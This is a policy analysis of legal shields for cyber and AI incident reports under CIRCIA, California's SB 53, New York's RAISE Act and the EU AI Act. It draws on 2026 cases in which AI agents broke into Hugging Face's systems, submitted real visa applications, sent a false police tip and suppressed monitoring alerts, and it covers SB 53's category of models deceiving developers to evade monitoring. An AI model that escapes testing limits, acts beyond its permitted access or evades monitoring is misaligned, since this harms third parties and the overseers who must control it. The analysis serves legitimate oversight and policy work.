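Suppose criminals enter a water company's network with an old password that nobody had cancelled. They lock its computers and demand money, and the company pays. Once CIRCIA's rules take effect, a company like this would have to report the attack within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a serious incident had occurred, and report the ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. Both reports would go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security.

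The company would have to describe the affected systems, the break-in, its dates and its effect on operations. In its 2024 proposed rule, CISA planned a web form with menus and text boxes for a fuller account. The company could answer some questions with "unknown at this time" but would have to send the missing details promptly once it learned them. A first report with few details is poor evidence that lawyers limited what the company disclosed, because after three days the company may not know what happened. Later updates would be a better test of whether it is being candid.

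Congress required reports because too few companies were volunteering them. The FBI obtained the victim list of Hive, a ransomware gang that had attacked more than 1,500 organisations in over 80 countries, and found that only about 20% of the victims had reported the attack to law enforcement (P'ng, 2025, *Breaking the Silence in Cyberspace*). A CISA official estimated in 2021 that companies reported about a quarter of ransomware intrusions.

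The Hive figure is unusually good evidence because it comes from the criminals' own records. Hospital regulators have no such list of errors to compare with the reports they receive. But the Hive figure does not show why the other victims didn't report, and many of them were outside the United States. P'ng writes that companies stay silent because they fear bad publicity, expect an investigation to be a burden, don't know which agency to call, or doubt that the government will give them anything useful in return. Legal protection would do little about most of these reasons.

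### What the law protects, clause by clause

Section 681e of Title 6 of the U.S. Code contains the protections, starting with confidentiality. Reports are exempt from the federal Freedom of Information Act and from state and local public records laws. The exemption applies whether or not the information is commercial or its release would cause harm, so it avoids the disputes over Exemption 4. CISA must also remove the victim's identity before sharing lessons from a report with other infrastructure companies or the public.

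Despite this confidentiality, other federal agencies can receive the information and use it for listed purposes, such as finding security weaknesses, preventing deaths and prosecuting crimes that arise from the incident. The public may still learn of the attack, since every state requires companies to tell people when someone has stolen their personal data.

CIRCIA also protects legal privilege. A company's confidential discussions with its lawyers are normally privileged, but the company can lose that privilege by showing them to an outsider. Under CIRCIA, a company that sends a report to CISA keeps any privilege or trade secret protection it already has, but gains no new privilege. The water company could therefore include its lawyers' conclusions about the old password and still have the right to withhold them from a plaintiff. P'ng wanted Congress to name the kinds of privilege this clause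 covers. In its proposed rule, CISA partly does this by interpreting the clause to include communications with lawyers and material prepared for litigation.

Federal, state and local regulators also may not regulate or penalise the company using information they obtained "solely" through its report to CISA. If the state's water regulator learned of the old password only from the report, it could not bring a case on that information, but it could use login records that it demanded after a customer complained. This restriction is weaker than the FAA's rule on reports to NASA, which also covers information derived from a report. Regulators may still use CIRCIA reports to write better security rules for everyone.

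The use restriction also does not apply if a regulator lets companies satisfy its own reporting rule by filing with CISA. The proposed rule gives the example of companies that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) regulates. They already have to send their cyber incident reports to CISA, and the TSA can use those reports.

A company that files one report for two purposes may therefore get less protection than one that files two, much as a hospital in Kentucky does. Companies have good reason to want fewer forms. P'ng counts 45 federal cyber reporting requirements across 22 agencies as of September 2023. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting CIRCIA's final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). But if more regulators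 accept the CISA report in place of their own, more will be free to use it.

Companies can also skip the CISA report if they have given substantially similar information to another agency that has a sharing agreement with CISA. CISA says in the proposed rule that a report to the other agency is not a CIRCIA report, so the use restriction does not cover it.

The bar on lawsuits covers only suits over the act of reporting. It would stop a supplier from suing the water company because the report revealed something confidential under their contract, but it would not stop customers from suing over the stolen data or the weak password. The proposed rule adds that a company could still be liable under a state consumer protection law, and that the bar does not excuse crimes.

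The last protection is an evidentiary privilege that applies in any proceeding before a court or regulator. The 1910 rule for railroads is narrower, covering only suits for damages. The privilege has no exception for regulators that accept CISA reports, so such a regulator could apparently act on the information in a report but not produce the report at a hearing.

The privilege also covers documents that the company created for the "sole purpose" of preparing the report. In CISA's reading, that includes a draft, or an email asking a colleague to confirm a date for the form. It does not include a forensic report that the company commissioned to find out how the criminals got in, even if the company copied parts of it into the form. The privilege does not cover the facts either. Prosecutors could not attach the CIRCIA report to an application for a search warrant, but they could use the information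 in it to support the application.

The forensic report is the water company's closest equivalent to a hospital's root cause analysis, but CIRCIA does not protect it. A plaintiff who obtained the report would lose little by not seeing the CISA form. The company could be frank on the form without giving plaintiffs much new evidence, but it might still be careful about what it asked its forensic investigators to write down.

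These clauses mostly stop reporting from making the company's legal position worse, but none of them offers immunity for poor security. Some lawyers doubt that the clauses protect companies even from the legal consequences of reporting. A commentary on Federal News Network argued that complying could in theory expose companies and their boards to liability despite the protections.

### The same terms for voluntary reports

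Suppose a second login check had stopped the criminals from using the old password. The water company would probably not have to report this, but it could choose to. Section 681c applies section 681e to voluntary reports "in the same manner and to the same extent" as to mandatory ones. This matters because the bar on lawsuits by itself mentions only mandatory reports.

The first version of section 681c, from March 2022, extended only "the protections" to voluntary reports. That December, Congress changed the wording to apply all of section 681e to them. Voluntary reporters therefore also have to accept the rules on how the government may use their information.

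Section 681c also covers optional details in mandatory reports. If the form asked only which account the criminals had used, the company could add that an engineer had asked for the account to be removed a year earlier, and this addition would have the same protection as the required answer. The candor argument predicts that companies will leave out this kind of detail. The company would have a reason to answer only the required questions if the law protected only those answers. If the law instead protected only voluntary details, a judge might have to go through the report line by line to separate them from the required answers, as the Kentucky courts did with hospital records.

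Equal protection also helps in borderline cases. A company may not know after three days whether an incident is serious enough to require a report, but under CIRCIA it can still predict its legal protection, which is the same either way.

P'ng is less hopeful that these protections will encourage voluntary reporting. He argues that the law leaves companies liable for the incident itself, and that a broader safe harbor might have been a stronger incentive to report. He also doubts that any acceptable incentive would be enough, since one strong enough to work might harm the public in other ways. He would instead extend mandatory reporting to nearly every organisation in the country, add the FBI as a second recipient, and keep CIRCIA's protections for the reports.

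P'ng would keep the legal protections even when reporting is mandatory, partly for the sake of cooperation and partly out of fairness. The reporting company is the victim of a crime, and he thinks it would be dangerous to use a process meant to help victims against them. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said that the agency did not want to "stab the wounded".

That reason is weaker for an AI developer whose own model has caused harm. The developer resembles the water company if hackers steal its model, but it is more like a railroad reporting a derailment if the model disables someone else's computers. In that case, the owner of those computers may want to see the report.

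A different kind of cyber reporting provides a little evidence on candor. In 2011 the US Securities and Exchange Commission advised public companies to disclose cyber incidents to investors. According to a former Justice Department official whom P'ng cites, the companies typically disclosed generic risks instead of the details of particular incidents. Those disclosures were public and had no protection like CIRCIA's, so their vagueness fits the candor argument. But the advice was not binding, and companies may have commercial reasons for telling investors as little as possible.

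CIRCIA's proposed rule would also strip a false report of its protections, and anyone who knowingly made a materially false statement could go to prison for up to five years. These penalties should discourage fabrication, but prosecutors would usually find deliberate omissions harder to prove.

### What happens to a company that stays silent

Section 681d sets no fine for failing to report, but it lets CISA ask the water company for information if the agency has reason to believe the company has hidden an attack. The company's answer has the same protection as a report filed on time. If CISA doesn't get an adequate answer within 72 hours, its director can issue a subpoena. If the company ignores the subpoena, the Attorney General can ask a court to enforce it, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt.

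Information that CISA obtains by subpoena puts the company at much greater risk. If the director decides that the facts may justify a penalty or a prosecution, CISA can send them to a regulator or the Attorney General, and the statute lets either use them against the company. The regulator could then penalise the water company for the old password based on the company's own answer to the subpoena, which it could not have done based on a report.

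CISA's proposal would remove every section 681e protection from subpoenaed information, including confidentiality and the evidentiary privilege, which is more than the statute clearly requires. The agency reasons that Congress did not explicitly extend the protections to subpoenaed answers, and it hopes that the risk of losing them will be an "incentive" to report or to answer the first request. A company might argue in court that a subpoenaed answer is still a report under the act and is therefore privileged.

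This penalty is possible only because the law protects mandatory reports. Aircraft operators cannot lose confidentiality by filing their accident forms late, because those forms were never confidential. CIRCIA's penalty is also harsher for companies with more to hide. If a regulator read its account of an attack, a company that had ignored its engineers' warnings would lose far more than one with good security. A fixed fine would cost both companies the same, and might be cheap for a large company compared with the lawsuits that could follow a damaging admission.

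The threat might also improve thin reports. CISA believes it can send a request to a company that has filed a deficient report, and that an incomplete or unclear answer is inadequate. An evasive company could therefore receive a subpoena, but CISA would first have to notice that the report was missing something.

The weakest point is CISA's first request, because a company can stay silent about an incident it thinks will remain secret and still receive full protection if it answers that request in time. Congress probably had good reasons for allowing this, since a company in the middle of an attack may miss a deadline without meaning to hide anything. Before CISA uses these powers, it must consider how hard it was to tell whether the incident was reportable.

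Companies that sell to the government risk more, because CISA's proposal would refer serious cases to officials who can suspend a company from federal contracts. Section 681d does not apply to state and local government bodies, so they risk less. For example, a city that runs its own water supply might have to report an incident, but CISA could not subpoena it under that section.

Removing protection will probably also make a company as guarded as the law allows when it answers a subpoena, because it knows that a prosecutor may read the answer. CISA can demand documents as well as answers, which would help, but it accepts less candor from these companies in the hope of getting earlier and franker reports from others. This is only worthwhile if subpoenas are rare. CISA will have to publish the number of requests and subpoenas each year, so outsiders should eventually be able to check whether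 they are.

### Two laws that protect only volunteers

Two older laws follow the inducement argument and protect only information that companies share by choice. Congress passed the first, the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, because the government needed information about weaknesses in privately owned infrastructure. The Act keeps what companies submit out of public records and limits its use in civil lawsuits. A submission counts as voluntary only if the agency has not used a legal power to compel it, so a document sent under such an order is not protected, even if the company would have sent it anyway.

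The 2002 law still matters because CIRCIA's mandatory reporting has not started. In *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, Mascellino (2026) reported in November that only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA. Other organisations could report voluntarily, and the program that administers the law could protect their information from disclosure.

The second law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects companies from liability when they share signs of a cyber threat with the federal government or with each other. A typical sign is the internet address of a server that criminals are using. The law also protects companies from antitrust liability, since competitors who exchange information might otherwise be accused of collusion.

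Sharing an indicator like this requires much less candor than reporting an incident, because an indicator mainly describes the attacker, while a good incident report also describes the victim's mistakes. The water company could warn others about the criminals' server without mentioning the old password. Companies might therefore keep sharing indicators without legal protection and still refuse to file frank incident reports. This possibility limits what we can conclude about incident reports from experience with the 2015 law.

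CIRCIA borrowed from that law. Its list of permitted government uses is broadly the same, but CIRCIA also lets the government use reports to investigate and prosecute crimes arising from the incidents they describe.

### The lapse of the 2015 law

The 2015 law's protections expired at the end of September 2025, when Congress failed to renew them before a partial government shutdown. Temporary funding laws have revived them for short periods. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports two lapses by late November 2026. The latest extension runs until 11 December 2026, according to *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

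The dispute is mainly about online speech and has little to do with whether the protections work. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that a long-term renewal has support from both parties, but that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, will not allow one without an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His Democratic counterpart, Gary Peters, accuses him of confusing the law, often called CISA 2015, with the agency with the same initials.

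This is almost ideal for a researcher because Congress removed a legal protection for reasons unrelated to how much companies were sharing, restored it, and then let it lapse again. If the protection matters, sharing should have fallen and recovered at about the same times, as incident reports did in Denmark when confidentiality ended and later returned. Nobody seems to have published the figures needed to check this.

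The best available evidence is the opinion of Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence. He told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in information sharing without a long-term renewal, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged other organisations from starting to share or sharing more.

This is thin evidence against the idea that sharing depends on legal protection. It carries more weight because Daniel supports renewing the law and had no obvious reason to play down the damage. But the protections were often in force during the year he was describing, so his comment is more about uncertainty than about their absence. The members of his group had also already built systems and relationships for sharing. Swedish air traffic controllers kept reporting without legal protection for similar reasons. Daniel's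 worry about newcomers suggests that the law may matter more for starting to share than for continuing.

Companies may also have expected Congress to restore the protections retroactively, as one of Peters' bills would have done for the first lapse. A company that thought this likely could keep sharing at little extra risk, so a permanent repeal might have reduced sharing more than the lapse did. Even with good figures, researchers would have to account for other changes during the same period. Daniel said that CISA was sending out fewer alerts, which he attributed to cuts in staff and funding, and companies may share less with an agency that sends them less information in return.

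*Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) describes industry groups' attempt in November to add a ten-year renewal of the law to the annual defense bill. Their lobbying shows that companies value the law's protections, but companies would want protection from lawsuits whether or not it changed how much they shared.

### Waiting for the CIRCIA rule

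CISA published its proposed rule in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it. In July 2026 the agency expected to finalise it by September, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and it was still pending on 10 November, according to Mascellino.

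The final rule may cover fewer organisations than the proposal, which would have applied to more than 300,000. Many commenters asked CISA for a narrower scope. *CISA announces town halls to gather input on CIRCIA proposed rule* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, suggests that the agency might agree, based on the topics it chose for public meetings. The statutory protections will remain whatever the rule covers, but some details here come from CISA's proposal and could change, including the loss of every protection after a subpoena.

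The bar on lawsuits also applies only to reports that conform to the final rule, so companies cannot safely rely on it until that rule exists. No court has had to decide when a document's "sole purpose" was to prepare a mandatory CIRCIA report, or whether a subpoenaed answer keeps its privilege. Above all, nobody can yet know how many companies will report as required or how frank they will be.

Even after the rule takes effect, the number of reports may be better evidence of the effect of the duty to report than of the legal protections, because companies will have the same protections whether or not they have to report. If reports rise sharply among water companies just above the rule's size threshold, but not among those just below it, the duty will be the likely cause. The comparison will not show what would have happened if Congress had imposed the same duty without protecting the reports.

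Only subpoenaed companies will answer without protection, and they would make a poor comparison because they had already refused to cooperate. A better test of candor might take incidents for which a forensic report later came out in court, and compare what each company told CISA with what its own investigators found. The law meant to make companies' reports more candid also keeps those reports from the public, so CISA would have to do the comparison itself or arrange confidential access for researchers.

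## AI laws in California, New York and the European Union

CIRCIA will protect companies' mandatory and voluntary cyber incident reports equally. The first AI reporting laws offer much less protection. They provide some confidentiality, but none stops a regulator or a court from using a report against the company that filed it.

### California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), or SB 53, applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that train a general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

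Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. This means a risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident, for example through a cyberattack without human supervision.
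- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

These definitions leave out many incidents. Suppose again that a company's AI agent cuts off power to part of a city. If nobody is hurt and the damage is well below $1 billion, the company probably doesn't have to report it, unless the agent also deceived the company. If an engineer stops the agent before the power goes out, the company is even less likely to have to report it. Deception is the only category that can apply when nobody has suffered any harm, so developers must report near misses only when they involve deception.

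SB 53 also encourages voluntary reports, but only of critical safety incidents that involve less powerful models. Whether a report is voluntary therefore depends on how powerful the model is, not on how serious the incident was. Voluntary reporting does not cover near misses.

The public records exemption has a similar gap. It covers "a report of a critical safety incident" submitted to the Office of Emergency Services under the reporting section. Mandatory reports clearly qualify. Voluntary reports about less powerful models probably do too, because the same section invites them. The act defines a critical safety incident as one involving a frontier model, so on a literal reading a less powerful model could never have one. But a court would be unlikely to adopt that reading, because it would leave the invitation to report incidents with less powerful models without effect.

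A developer that volunteers a near miss has weaker protection, because the exemption does not mention near misses and the developer would have to rely on more general exemptions in the public records law. It could get a clearer promise of confidentiality by presenting the event as a critical safety incident, but the state's form includes a question about why the incident qualifies. A developer that is unsure whether it must report might therefore have to argue in writing that its own model had shown a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

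The exemption also applies only to reports sent to the Office of Emergency Services. An urgent notice to the police might need a different exemption.

The legislature justified the exemption by saying that publishing these reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. It did not mention encouraging companies to report or to be frank. SB 53 protects mandatory reports, as the candor argument recommends, but is poor evidence that legislators accepted that argument.

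SB 53 gives the developer no other protection. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. They must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security, but the act does not restrict what the recipients do with the reports. A copy sent to the federal government would fall under the federal Freedom of Information Act, and the developer might have to argue that Exemption 4 applies. SB 53 also preserves all rights and remedies under other laws, so an injured person can sue and ask the developer for its own copy of the report.

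Under SB 53, a "large" frontier developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, can face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report. That is less than 0.2% of its annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the act sets no penalty for them.

The law also requires little detail. A report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but does not have to. If it volunteered an explanation of why its safeguards failed, the exemption would cover that too, but the state could use the explanation in court.

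Large developers must separately send summaries to the state, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The public records exemption also covers these summaries, and only officials with a specific need to know may see them. The state could learn of some near misses this way, although a summary of risk assessments may contain little detail about any particular event.

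SB 53 gives more protection to employees who report than to companies that do. Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents may tell the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The company may not retaliate, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. The employee's report is exempt from the public records law even if no critical safety incident has occurred. An engineer's report of an alarming near miss could therefore be confidential even if the company's report of the same event was not.

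### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes the act's definition of a critical safety incident as essentially the same as California's. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and uses essentially the same definition. The New York and Illinois laws both give developers 72 hours to report an incident.

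Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer has 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it determines that the incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe so. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's. As with reports under CIRCIA, a report filed within three days may lack detail even if the developer is hiding nothing. The developer may amend the report later but does not have to, as in California, whereas CISA's proposed cyber rule would require updates.

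New York's RAISE Act lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but its reporting section has no provision for voluntary reports from developers. The act's exemption from the state's freedom of information law is worded almost the same as California's. As in California, a developer that chose to report a near miss would have no clear claim to confidentiality.

New York gives copies of reports more protection. If the state office that receives a report sends it to another government body, the report stays exempt from the state's freedom of information law. But the office must consider sending reports to the attorney general. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that the attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later violation. Sending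 reports to the official who can penalise the developer is almost the opposite of the FAA's decision to have NASA receive pilots' reports.

Private individuals cannot sue under the RAISE Act, but this doesn't protect incident reports, because someone harmed by an AI system can still sue under other laws and request the reports in discovery.

Both states will publish anonymized totals every year, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. The first totals may be very low. Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no AI breakout so far had clearly met the states' definition.

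### The European Union

The EU AI Act has two reporting duties. Article 55 applies to providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the act classes as posing systemic risk. They must report "relevant information about serious incidents" and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

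Under Article 73, a company that provides a high-risk AI system must tell national market surveillance authorities about serious incidents, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). The normal deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, according to the practical guide *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for widespread infringements and some very severe incidents. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the provider may file an incomplete report first and finish it later, and must then investigate and take corrective action.

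The act's definition of a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). This is broader than the American definitions because one seriously ill person or one serious breach of rights could be enough. But if an AI agent cut off a city's power for an afternoon, the outage might not meet the infrastructure test, since engineers could reverse it.

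Neither article creates a voluntary scheme for near misses. If a company volunteers information anyway, Article 78 should still help protect it. The article requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the act to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in their work, including trade secrets, whether or not the company had to supply it. Voluntary reports therefore have a clearer claim to confidentiality in the EU than in California or New York. The claim is not absolute, because Article 78 does not give reports a blanket exemption from the EU's rules on public access to documents.

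The AI Act neither protects companies from enforcement when they report incidents nor restricts how the reports can be used, even though EU aviation law gives individual reporters both protections. This is possibly because the reporting duty is partly meant to hold companies accountable. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* lists accountability among the aims of Article 73, alongside detecting risks early. The Commission's form for general-purpose models states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, so the AI Office cannot treat filing a report as a confession, but it can still use the facts in the report.

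The table shows the shields for companies' incident reports under each law.

| Shield | Law | Mandatory report | Voluntary report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | SB 53 (California) | Exempt from the state public records law | Probably exempt if it concerns a critical safety incident involving a less powerful model; no specific exemption for near misses |
| Confidentiality | RAISE Act (New York) | Exempt from the state freedom of information law | No specific exemption for near misses |
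| Confidentiality | EU AI Act | Article 78 duty of confidentiality | Same duty |
| Enforcement immunity | All three | None | None |
| Use restriction | All three | None | None |
| Evidentiary privilege | All three | None | None |

Under the inducement argument, voluntary reports should get stronger protection than mandatory ones, but California and New York give them weaker protection when they cover near misses. This is most likely an oversight. Both legislatures wrote the exemption for the reports they required and seem to have given little thought to companies that report more than they have to.

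### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during an internal evaluation, OpenAI's agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected any other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

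*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that, according to California officials, the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Three of the law's four categories are easy to rule out, because there were no reports of deaths or injuries and nothing to suggest $1 billion in damage. The fourth, deception, is harder to judge from outside. It depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI, whether the evaluation was designed to provoke that, and how much the event revealed about catastrophic risk. OpenAI was in the best position to answer these questions, so a developer has a lot of influence over whether its own incident counts.

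Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom had been wrong to veto Wiener's earlier, broader bill. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans (CalMatters, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, that the state still has to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents.

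*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad US requirement for developers to disclose dangerous model behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm.

### OpenAI's notice to the EU

OpenAI also notified the EU's AI Office. Lawyers disagree about whether it had to.

Fischer and Presta think the definition of a serious incident arguably does not cover the intrusion, which did not kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure or seriously harm property. Commission guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding. Herbosch (2026) disagrees with Fischer and Presta, arguing in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's incident was reportable, but warns that future incidents may not be.

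The other dispute is whether the AI Act covers incidents during testing. The act exempts research, testing and development, and the incident happened during an evaluation. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that the act "very clearly doesn't apply" to that stage, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). An unnamed Commission official replied that the act becomes enforceable if a model escapes its testing environment and affects the EU market. The Commission thinks this condition is met because Hugging Face has customers in the EU.

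Whether Article 55 applied matters less for confidentiality in the EU than it would in California, because Article 78 should cover the notice either way. It matters much more for penalties, because a late or incomplete notice could itself break the law if Article 55 applied. If it did not, OpenAI had volunteered information to a regulator that was about to gain enforcement powers and had made no promise about how it would use the information.

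Those powers took effect on 2 August. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

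In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that an Anthropic model had broken into the systems of three other organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had volunteered some documents, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and requested more information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. As of early December, the AI Office did not appear to have announced a finding against either company.

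The "insufficient" documents may be weak evidence for the candor argument, because OpenAI may have written them before it finished its investigation. OpenAI published its own detailed account on 26 August. If the AI Office's request to OpenAI was among those it sent on 24 August, the office had probably judged documents that predated the end of the investigation. OpenAI had no immunity or use restriction and apparently told the regulator less than it wanted to know, but a company with full protection might have sent much the same documents.

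The requests are also weak evidence that reporting draws regulatory scrutiny. Virkkunen said the first ones went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. OpenAI might have received questions about its security even if it had never contacted the AI Office, although the notice may have made them more pointed.

### The lawsuit in California

In the United States, the consequences came mostly from state attorneys general. About two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, 15 of them told the company to preserve all materials related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office, describes the coalition's demand for transparency and accountability. Preserving evidence helps investigators and is little burden for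 an honest company, but a demand to do so also gives the company's lawyers reason to expect a case.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Bonta sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. He is seeking court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

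The state had therefore decided that the incident did not require a report, and two months later it sued OpenAI over the same incident. These actions are legally consistent because SB 53 leaves other remedies intact, so falling below the reporting threshold gave OpenAI no protection.

Some of the evidence in California's complaint came from OpenAI's own publications. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI's spokesperson cited the company's detailed technical reports as proof that it had been transparent, and said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major lab had identified.

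A use restriction on incident reports would not have kept these publications out of the case, because OpenAI had released them to the public. It would have helped OpenAI only if the company had instead given the information to a regulator in confidence, and then other developers and the public would have learned less.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If the allegation is true and both figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI had disclosed at most about a third of these incidents to the public. Hardly any other evidence exists on how many incidents AI developers leave undisclosed. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, and it is unclear what OpenAI would have disclosed under a law that protected its reports. Still, the allegation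 suggests that a subpoena, or the prospect of one, can produce information that voluntary disclosure does not.

### What another developer might learn

Suppose OpenAI had sent California a report under SB 53 in July as a precaution. If officials had accepted it as a report of a critical safety incident, it would have been exempt from the public records law. If they had decided that the incident fell below the threshold, OpenAI could not have been sure of that exemption. Either way, the attorney general could have read the report and used it in the lawsuit. Filing might have weakened the complaint's claim that OpenAI lacked transparency, but it would not have legally protected OpenAI from the rest of the case.

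A cautious lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude that the company should report only when it is sure it must. OpenAI's handling of a different incident shows the danger of waiting. After one of its agents breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, OpenAI waited a month to tell the government, then emailed a general public inbox. Fischer and Presta report that it later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its internal investigation. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked for comment.

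The lawyer might also notice that partial disclosure is risky. Bonta used the gap between 27 and 80 to argue that OpenAI had misled the public. He could not have made that comparison if a company had published nothing, though it could still have faced a deception claim if it had made false promises about safety. A company that had published all 80 would have been harder to accuse of concealment, but it would have given him many more examples of unsafe testing. Without legal protection, a company has to guess which choice exposes it to the most legal risk.

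These pressures will be strongest when nobody outside the company knows about the incident. OpenAI had little prospect of keeping the intrusion into Hugging Face's systems quiet, because Hugging Face could discover it. A developer whose agent breaks the rules only inside the company's own network could expect to keep the matter private. In California or New York, the developer would often have no duty to report the incident, and no clear promise of confidentiality if it did. Bot Mutiny reports that the EU's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, has already raised concerns that many incidents may go unreported.

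## The US government's demand for AI incident reports in autumn 2026

On 8 October 2026, Anthropic told the US State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic had told the model to fill in a practice copy of the form. According to Hoefer, the practice copy failed to load, so the model found and submitted the real form. The department processed none of the applications.

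Anthropic told the public the next day. It confirmed several incidents without naming the systems affected, according to Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026). In another of the incidents, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of about two months.

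Anthropic apparently had no legal duty to make these reports, and nobody had promised to protect it if it did. Under the inducement argument, a company in this position will usually keep quiet. But the State Department already had the applications and might have traced them, so silence was risky too. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, which requires telling investors about serious risks. Other companies were less forthcoming. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) notes that AI firms often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

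### An obligation with no penalty

The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on AI policy, responded on 9 October. In a statement to Axios, which Aydogan relays, it told all AI companies that disclosing and remedying such incidents was a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. The statement did not specify a penalty or means of enforcement.

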